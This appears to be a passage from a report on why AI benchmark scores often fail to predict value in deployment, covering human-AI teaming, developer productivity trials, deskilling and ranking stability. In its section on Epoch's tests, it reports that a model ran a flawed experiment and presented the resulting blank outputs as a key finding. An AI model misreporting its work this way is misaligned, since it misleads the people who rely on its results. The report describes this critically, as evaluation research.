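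Newer tests try to account for some of this context. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This addresses much of METR's criticism. But it applies the standards of the projects in the test, so a firm with unusual rules would have to check those separately. Maintainers' standards also seem to vary, since METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that had already been merged.

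### Choosing what to measure

FrontierCode can base its standard on maintainers' decisions, but most workplaces have no equivalent decision for evaluators to copy. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* proposes a way to develop a standard by turning people's concerns about a system into named, observable properties before anyone chooses a metric. This process is called context specification.

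An organisation starts by interviewing the people who will buy, use, supervise or be affected by the system, and by reading its own policies and records. It groups their concerns and defines each as a construct. It then describes how the system might plausibly affect each construct and lists the evidence that would reveal the effect. Some of that evidence can come from tests on a computer, and the rest requires watching people at work. The result is a short document called a context brief, which also records what nobody yet knows.

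The proposal's example is a rail operator that uses AI to rank job applicants, where staff worry about relying on the tool too much. The brief suggests this could happen because recruiters who are short of time will accept whoever is at the top of the list. It proposes observing how often recruiters overrule the ranking and in which direction, which a test of the ranking model could not measure.

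Ordering a wheelchair for a patient is a good candidate for this treatment. It comes from Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues' *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in US health care. One interviewee, a doctoral student in biomedical data science, explained that the order passes between nurses, doctors and administrators and involves a lot of forms. Somebody also has to check the patient's insurance, find out whether a chair is available and fit delivery around the discharge date. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of this undone. A context brief for such an agent might contain entries like these:

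| Concern | Construct | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Will the chair be there when the patient goes home? | Timely delivery | Days between discharge and delivery |
| Will nurses still have to chase the paperwork? | Rework | Calls and corrected forms per order |
| Will the insurer pay? | Approval | Share of orders approved at the first attempt |

The forms' accuracy would probably affect the last two entries, so it would still be worth testing. But if orders usually stall because the supplier has no chairs, an agent that fills in forms perfectly will rarely get anyone home sooner.

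There is little evidence that the method works. The rail operator is hypothetical, and nobody has yet compared organisations that write a context brief with similar ones that do not. By the proposal's own account, many organisations also lack the skills for it, and their internal documents are often out of date. The interviews describe the problem but do not measure how common it is. They are also not fully independent support for the wider argument, because their lead researchers worked on the 84-paper review too. One interviewee described a success, in which an assistant for programming brain implants cut a clinician's time from 15 minutes to five per patient, with the clinician still approving each change.

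### Too many places to test

One objection to testing for contextual fit is that nobody could test a system everywhere. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, want benchmarks for Latin America that each specify a task, a professional field and a variety of language, such as extracting information from medical records in Chilean Spanish. Covering 20 tasks in 10 fields and 20 varieties of language would already require 4,000 benchmarks. They say that writing one requires the skills of an expert in the field, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a software developer, and that hardly anyone has them all.

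This is a strong objection to a public benchmark for every setting, but a buyer needs results for only one setting. Places can also share a method without sharing a benchmark. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis at each of four health systems and pooled the results without moving any patient data. Some checks do not involve the AI. Somebody could have discovered the dim rooms and slow connections in the Thai clinics before installing anything, and a hospital can time its own blood counts.

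Evaluation is harder for small institutions because they see too few cases. If a hospital has 50 sepsis patients in a year and the alarm catches 30 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. Such a hospital would do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals, but it would first have to decide which hospitals are similar. Michigan and Oregon are both large academic centres, but their alert settings differed by a factor of two.

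### Benchmarks built from professional work

Another objection is that the best new benchmarks already contain the context that older ones lacked. OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and by December OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture, and an agent succeeds on a project if a reasonable client would accept the result. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

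Models have advanced a long way since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what they can do now. But they still show that two tests of realistic paid work, published about a month apart, can give a buyer very different impressions of the same generation of AI. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and more design work, so a firm would need to know which test its own work resembles before using either figure.

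These benchmarks reflect the context that members of a profession share. An expert who grades a legal memo for GDPval knows what lawyers expect of one, much as a maintainer knows what good code looks like. But GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and OpenAI left out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, private software or conversations with other people. These parts of a job vary most from one workplace to the next. METR suspects that its warning about SWE-bench also applies to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by another organisation.

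In a GDPval-style test of discharge letters, the assistant would receive the patient's notes in an organised folder, but on the ward it has to find them in the record system. The hospital could reasonably use the benchmark to cut ten suppliers to three, then test those three by connecting them to a copy of its own records.

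## Human factors: how people use, trust and are changed by AI

Testing an assistant on a copy of the hospital's records shows how well it drafts letters there, but not what doctors will do with the drafts. Human factors cover four things that a hospital needs to measure separately, though a general satisfaction survey can easily mix them together.

| Notion | Question for the hospital | Possible measure |
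|---|---|---|
| Usability | Is the assistant easy to work with? | Workload questionnaire |
| Trust calibration | Do doctors rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? | Drafts they accept and correct |
| Joint performance | How good are the letters that doctor and assistant produce together? | Mistakes in signed letters |
| Lasting effects on skill | How well do doctors write letters without it later on? | Unaided letters before and after a year of use |

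A good result on one of these can come with a bad result on another. If the assistant produces a finished letter with one click, doctors will find the assistant very easy to use but may be less inclined to check the letter.

### How a more accurate assistant can lead to worse letters

Suppose assistant A makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 100 letters it drafts for a hospital's doctors. The doctors have learned to be wary of it and catch 14 of the 20, so six faulty letters leave the hospital. Assistant B makes a serious mistake in only 10 of every 100 drafts. Because the doctors rarely see it fail, they start to skim and catch only two of the 10, so eight faulty letters leave the hospital.

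If *a* is the share of drafts without a serious mistake, *c* is the share of faulty drafts that doctors catch and correct, and doctors never spoil a good draft, then

share of letters sent with a mistake = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

B makes mistakes in 10% of cases, half A's rate, but doctors miss 80% of B's mistakes and only 30% of A's. Uncaught mistakes therefore affect 8% of cases with B and 6% with A. Doctors would have to catch at least four in ten of B's mistakes, rather than two, for B to be as safe as A. B could still be the better purchase if skimming saves a lot of time, but a buyer can't determine that from its accuracy score.

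Vigilance can vary as much as it does in this example. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also measured reliance from what the physicians did:

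relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the physician was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = own answers kept ÷ cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong

The physicians switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Both rates are about 64%, and with perfect calibration both would be 100%. When the AI was wrong, the physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the citations backed the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did.

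The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those already leaning towards the AI's answer may have judged them more generously. The result still complicates the case for linking each sentence of a draft letter to its source, because the links could also make a wrong draft more convincing.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Going by the counts in the CORA study, the system's own answers were right in 87.5% of the same decisions. The physicians did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone.

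*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

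Two of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people using the AI got 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI again got 73%, and people using the AI got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (an effect size of 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (an effect size of 0.54).

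Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a new version of the analysis that covers generative AI. AI agents find the studies and extract the results, and they will keep adding new studies. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, with similar findings. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers without anyone noticing, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

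Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Researchers usually test whether AI helps people, but seldom whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. A hospital needs to know this too, because it has to decide whether having a doctor review the AI's output is worth the time.

Studies of clinicians are equally mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. The three studies that measured time showed no saving on average, though that estimate was uncertain by more than four minutes in either direction.

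People may still have something to add. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes gains as well documented when researchers merge independent human and AI judgements statistically. The difficulty seems to arise when people see the AI's answer and have to decide what to do with it. Dividing the work may help, since combinations in *AutoAnalysis* did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. However, that comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

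### Members of the public asking for medical advice

People can also do badly with an accurate system even when they don't trust it too much. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). It gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a severe headache that starts suddenly after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

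When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

People left out important symptoms in their conversations with the model, and when it suggested a relevant condition, they often didn't include it in their answer. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain and received opposite advice about whether to seek emergency care.

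Automation bias can't be the main explanation, because people who copied a model with 94.9% accuracy would have done very well. The models had an advantage when tested alone because they received the whole scenario, whereas participants had to work out what was worth typing. Real patients have to do that too, so a test that skips this step leaves out part of what patients must do. However, the participants were imagining their symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information.

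Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reached a much more favourable result with models of the same generation. They analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions and each person's ability, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. A small Llama model raised it by 16 points, although it got only 39% right by itself. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were doing more than copying.

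The researchers also applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice but couldn't reply to it. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may help people notice errors, but the medical trial allowed conversation too. Its results probably differed because an exam question already contains the relevant facts, while somebody with a headache has to decide which facts are relevant.

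Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. Their highest estimate of the correlation between the two was 0.64. A hospital therefore can't assume that the doctors who write the best letters on their own will also get the best letters from an AI assistant.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The measure was

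*S* = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

After adjusting for task difficulty, the researchers estimated that using AI increased completion time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had cut it to 80.

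Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, perhaps because an expert on a project has less to gain from help. Even so, some of them found the work less tiring with AI, a benefit that completion times don't measure.

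Some of what people report about their work is still useful to researchers. The working times also came from the programmers, who logged how long they spent on each task. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times when AI was allowed. But they misjudged how long the same job would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so the comparison came from random assignment. A hospital can reasonably ask doctors how long a letter took, but it shouldn't rely on their estimates of how much time the assistant saved.

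Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming, since their participants were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards. The study also used early-2025 tools, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The slowdown is now best treated as a historical result, but the gap between how fast developers thought they were and their measured speed is still relevant.

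METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). These are METR's latest experimental estimates, and both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR stresses that the figures are probably too low. The trial lost programmers who refused to work without AI, as well as many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

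A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the jobs where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and the other eight to nine and a half hours each. The true saving is 22 hours out of 100, or 22%. If the programmer keeps the first two jobs out of the trial, the researchers will observe a saving of four hours out of 80, or 5%.

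METR estimated an overall speedup of 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Reweighting the data can't fully correct for the tasks and people that never entered the trial.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported far larger gains. The median respondent in early 2026 said they worked three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as making an attractive chart of their data.

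METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey may overrepresent enthusiasts. AI probably speeds up many programmers by now, but neither the trial nor the survey reliably measures how much.

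### Measuring workload, trust and reliance

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. On the last scale, a high rating means a poor performance. In the full version, people also go through all 15 pairs of these items and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they choose it, and

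workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a doctor rates time pressure at 80, mental demand and effort at 60 each, frustration at 50, performance at 40 and physical demand at 10. The plain average, which many researchers use to save time, is 50. If the doctor gives these items weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order, the weighted average is 64. A hospital comparing two AI assistants has to use the same scoring method for both.

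A low score means the work felt easy. This could be because the assistant writes good letters or because the doctor has stopped checking them, so the hospital also needs to check the signed letters for mistakes.

TrAAIT, a 2023 questionnaire from a US cancer centre, measures clinicians' trust in a particular AI tool. Its 20 items take about five minutes and cover matters such as whether the tool is reliable and useful and whether its information is credible. The scale was developed with 93 clinicians who used an AI communication tool and tested on 73 who dictated notes with AI speech recognition. In the study's model, trust explained 56% of the variation in clinicians' willingness to adopt a tool.

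TrAAIT is therefore useful for finding out why staff avoid an assistant, but a higher score isn't always better. Clinicians who give top marks to a tool that is often wrong trust it too much. To measure calibration, the hospital has to compare how much clinicians rely on the tool with how accurate it is, as the CORA study did. The hospital could give doctors drafts about invented patients, with deliberate mistakes in some, and count how many mistakes they correct and how many good passages they needlessly change. Doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the results would probably be better than in everyday work.

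Some measures of human factors, such as a count of corrected mistakes, are as objective as a benchmark score. Questionnaires are too subjective to set beside accuracy when a hospital uses them as evidence of something else, such as time saved or safety, but they are the right way to learn about people's experience. In the Stanford pilot, evaluators could use the logs to measure how little time doctors saved, but they had to ask the doctors to learn that they felt less burnt out.

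### What people can do without the AI afterwards

The trials above measured people while they had access to AI or soon after they used it. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluators should also test people without AI after they have spent time using it, because good assisted work can hide a loss of ability. Research on this is at an early stage, and three prominent studies measured somewhat different things.

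*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two GPT-4 tutors with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students at one large school in Turkey. One tutor worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost, about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the protective version than without AI. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had an AI tutor. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

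A benchmark of the two tutors' mathematics would have missed the difference, because both used the same model. The study covers only a few sessions at one school, so it can't show whether the students would have caught up later. Its participants were also there to learn, so the findings may not apply to the many workers who only need to get a job done.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and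 22.4% of 648 patients after. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to the AI pointing things out.

There are other possible explanations, because the researchers could not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months. The clinics also became much busier, doing 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The study is a good reason to keep checking doctors' unaided detection rates, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lost.

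Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can find out why code fails. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

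How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the patterns where people asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and from 24% to 39% in those where they handed over the coding or debugging. People chose their own approach, though, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and also learned more.

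The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what people would remember a month later. Participants were also told to finish as fast as they could, which may have discouraged AI users from stopping to understand the code.

Only the colonoscopy study concerns the loss of a skill people already had. The other two concern failure to acquire a skill, and they provide stronger evidence because the researchers assigned AI use at random. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI companies' usage records show which tasks people do with AI but not what those people could do alone. Fan concludes that existing measurements can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, and proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to separate tests of their ability.

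Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Few people regret being unable to work out a square root by hand, for example. Doctors' ability to write letters unaided matters to the hospital because the assistant will sometimes be unavailable, and because a doctor who can't write a good letter may not notice when the assistant's is poor.

### Who still checks the work

A more fundamental objection is that human factors will matter less as AI systems do more work on their own. The evidence on joint performance partly supports this. When an AI system is better than the people supervising it, their corrections can make the result worse, as they did with the fake hotel reviews. For a task like that, the hospital might do better to remove the human check than to study it.

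Many organisations can't remove human oversight, however. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that even the systems in US health care that suppliers call autonomous agents work under near-total human oversight. Safety, regulation and liability are all part of the reason. Under US malpractice law, a doctor can be liable for following harmful AI advice and also for ignoring good advice. A higher accuracy score doesn't change who is liable. The study used 20 interviews from the second half of 2025, which is too few to show how common each arrangement is.

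People outside medicine also commonly check AI output. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reports that AI helps people deliver work faster but that they then have to fix its output. In software teams, the time colleagues need for review can limit the benefit of AI's speed.

Greater AI autonomy gives people less to do but makes their remaining work harder. Shen and Tamkin note that people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to read and debug it, and the AI users in their study fell furthest behind in debugging. It is also hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in one draft out of 1,000, a doctor who signs 20 letters a day will be given one about every 50 working days, but has to read every draft carefully to catch it.

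If nobody checks an AI system's work, its user's workload and trust no longer affect the result. Before a hospital lets an AI assistant's letters go unchecked, it should compare the assistant's unchecked letters with those that doctors have reviewed under normal working conditions. If the doctors catch hardly any mistakes, their review does very little to protect patients, even though signing the letters makes them responsible for any errors.

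## Whether benchmark scores predict value in use

A hospital relies on benchmark scores because it can't watch its doctors use every available AI assistant for a year. According to premise 4, the scores predict deployment value too poorly to replace such a trial. Whether this is true depends on what the hospital wants to learn from the scores.

Suppose three assistants score 90, 80 and 70 on a benchmark, but on the wards doctors can sign only 65%, 55% and 45% of the assistants' letters after light editing. A hospital that read the top score as nine usable letters in ten would overestimate the best assistant's performance. The scores still rank the assistants correctly, so the hospital could use them to choose the best of the three. If next year's versions score higher and doctors can sign more of their letters, the scores will also have tracked the direction of progress.

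To see when each kind of inference fails, let *s* be an assistant's score and *d* the points it loses between the test and the ward. Its performance in use is then

*v* = *s* − *d*

The score is wrong about the level whenever *d* is large. It is wrong about the ranking of two assistants, where the first has the higher score, only if

*d*₁ − *d*₂ > *s*₁ − *s*₂

In the example, every assistant loses 25 points, so their order stays the same. If the top assistant also can't list drugs in the format the record system accepts, and so loses 40 points instead, it ends up at 50, below its rival's 55. Competing products often differ by only a point or two, so a small difference in *d* can reverse their order. Several years of progress can add dozens of points, which a difference in *d* is much less likely to cancel out.

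Several results in earlier sections are evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of how well a model will perform in use. In the trial of medical advice, people using the models did far worse than the models alone, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted far fewer code changes than the automatic tests had passed. The case for benchmarks therefore has to rest on whether they rank models correctly and show whether models are improving.

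### Rankings that survive a change of test

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that absolute scores often fail to carry over to new data. But he argues that the ranking of models often does carry over, and that this is why benchmarks were useful to researchers.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing models on new versions of two standard test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models that had done best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones, and the gap between weak and strong models grew slightly. The old scores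 were therefore a good guide to choosing a model, although they overstated its accuracy on new pictures.

Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt tried a bigger change in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in other ways, and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Language models are harder to rank, because their developers choose their own training data and some of it resembles the tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and two colleagues compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks often disagreed about which models were better. The rankings agreed much more closely when every model received the same training for each benchmark before being tested. This suggests that models do differ in some general ability, but the finding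 is less useful to a hospital than to a researcher, because the hospital buys an assistant as it comes and can't train every candidate first. Desai and colleagues found that even safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models in unrelated orders.

All these studies compare one test with another. Testing on the new ImageNet pictures involved no users who might misunderstand an answer and no record system that might reject it. The replications therefore show that one part of *d*, the loss from moving to new data, tends to be similar for different models, but they don't show that the parts due to fit and human factors are similar too.

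### Better models and faster workers

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run experiments that come closer to measuring value in use. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of computing power. For each tenfold increase in training computing power, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. At that rate, a translation that takes an hour with one model would take about 46 minutes with a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power.

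A second experiment, from 2025, covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in models cut task time by about 8%. The gains were smaller for agentic tasks, in which the model had to use tools and carry out several steps.

These results are the strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks, because the experiments assigned models of different ability to real professionals and measured what the professionals achieved. They support the claim about direction, but Merali related productivity to training compute and release date, not to benchmark scores. Scores rise with both, so they would probably have shown a similar trend, but a trend across 13 models is little help in comparing two that are nearly equal. Each model was used for fewer than 140 of the 1,800 tasks on average, too few to separate models that close. The tasks were also short and ready-made,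 so participants did not have to fit the model into an organisation's routines.

### Leading models at Epoch's own work

Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and has also tested leading models on the work of its own staff. In an October test, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

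*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It gave those models so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at work that called for judgement.

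In November, Epoch ran the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

The two results are clear evidence that a top score does not mean a model is ready for a job. They are less informative about ranking, though the October test offers a hint. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The two tied on Epoch's own tasks. A difference of two or three points is apparently little help in deciding which model an office should choose, and a buyer could have ranked either model first by picking different benchmarks.

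Epoch's standard may also be stricter than it looks. Managers often send back work by competent people, just as METR's maintainers rejected some of the human-written code. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If evaluators remove each task once models can do it, models will keep failing the test however much they improve.

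That dropped task is still good evidence of the direction of progress, since Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. It also suggests why higher scores may bring no visible benefit for a while and then a large one. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance is 65%, the model will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 95% it will do so 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Someone who only wants work that needs no correction would see almost no benefit from the first 65 points and a large one from the last five. Work that falls short can still save time if it is quick to fix, so real benefits should rise more smoothly than in this example.

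Popularity is a poor substitute for such tests, because even an exact count of an agent's users would not show whether it helped them. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 50 agents and found almost no correlation (0.05) between benchmark performance and adoption, which it measured from public signs such as downloads. Missing data may explain much of this apparently strong support for premise 4. Agents without published benchmark scores received a default of 0.5, and agents without public code or downloads received zero for adoption. OpenAI's Codex, for example, had the second-highest coding score among the 11 agents that had one, but an adoption score of zero.

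### Checking the failures in health care, finance and retail

The case against benchmarks rests largely on accounts of systems that did well in tests and badly in use. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues give such accounts from three industries. In medicine, they write, diagnostic agents with 95% accuracy on benchmarks ended up in limited advisory roles because nobody had measured trust or how well the agents fitted into clinical work.

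The source they cite for this, MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), describes two reviews of software for diagnosing covid or predicting how ill a patient would become. The epidemiologist Laure Wynants led one, which examined 232 algorithms, and the machine-learning researcher Derek Driggs led the other, which examined 415. Neither review found any tool fit for clinical use. The article contains no figure of 95%, no account of tools moving to advisory roles, and no claim that a lack of trust was to blame.

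These tools were prediction models, not agents, and most of their problems came from the data. Some developers unknowingly tested a model on images that had been used to train it. Many used chest scans of children as their examples of patients without covid, so their models learned to recognise children. Driggs's group found that its model predicted risk partly from whether the patient was lying down for the scan, since the sickest patients usually were. Other models responded to the lettering that particular hospitals used on their scans.

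The covid tools show that a published accuracy figure can badly misstate performance in use. But a careful accuracy test on patients from a new hospital would have exposed most of these faults without anyone measuring trust or workflow. These cases support stricter technical testing, which is a different remedy from the one Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues offer weaker support for their broadest figure, that realised returns are often less than 25% of forecasts. They cite *The economic potential of generative AI*, a report that the consultancy McKinsey first published in June 2023. The report estimates what generative AI could add to the economy and does not record what companies later earned. They also cite it for the double-digit productivity gains that they doubt, and for the claim that measures of customer experience routinely worsen by 15% to 40%.

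Several smaller claims have similar problems.

| Claim | Problem with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Medical triage systems made "little to no difference" | The covid article does not contain these words. It reports a consensus at workshops that AI had "little, if any, impact" on the pandemic |
| Projected returns in health care fall by 70–80% | The reference is to an article about health systems' plans for 2025, which the paper dates to February 2016 |
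| Financial agents get worse within months | The cited article is about whether AI makes markets more volatile, and the paper places it in a human-resources journal |
| Only about 3% of health data is used in live deployments | This concerns the use of data, not whether accurate tools fail |

The incidents are better supported than the statistics. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. McDonald's ended its trial of automated drive-through ordering with IBM, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer, and New York City's chatbot told businesses that they could do illegal things. But the paper gives no benchmark score for any of the four systems, and without evidence that they scored well, their failures are not evidence that high scores mislead. Getting drive-through orders wrong is also a failure of accuracy, which technical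 metrics do measure.

None of the four systems fits the paper's definition of an agent well. DPD's and New York's mainly answered questions, McDonald's took orders by voice, and the Air Canada conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The accounts therefore provide little evidence that highly rated agents fail for human or organisational reasons. The claim may still be true. The sepsis alarm and the Thai eye clinics support it better than these accounts do, though neither case involved an agent.

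### Twenty-eight cases and three kinds of failure

Mondal and Bhardwaj assembled a larger collection, covering education, software, health care and law, and sorted it by what went wrong. The first kind of failure, which they call proxy displacement, is relying on a proxy without evidence of its construct validity.

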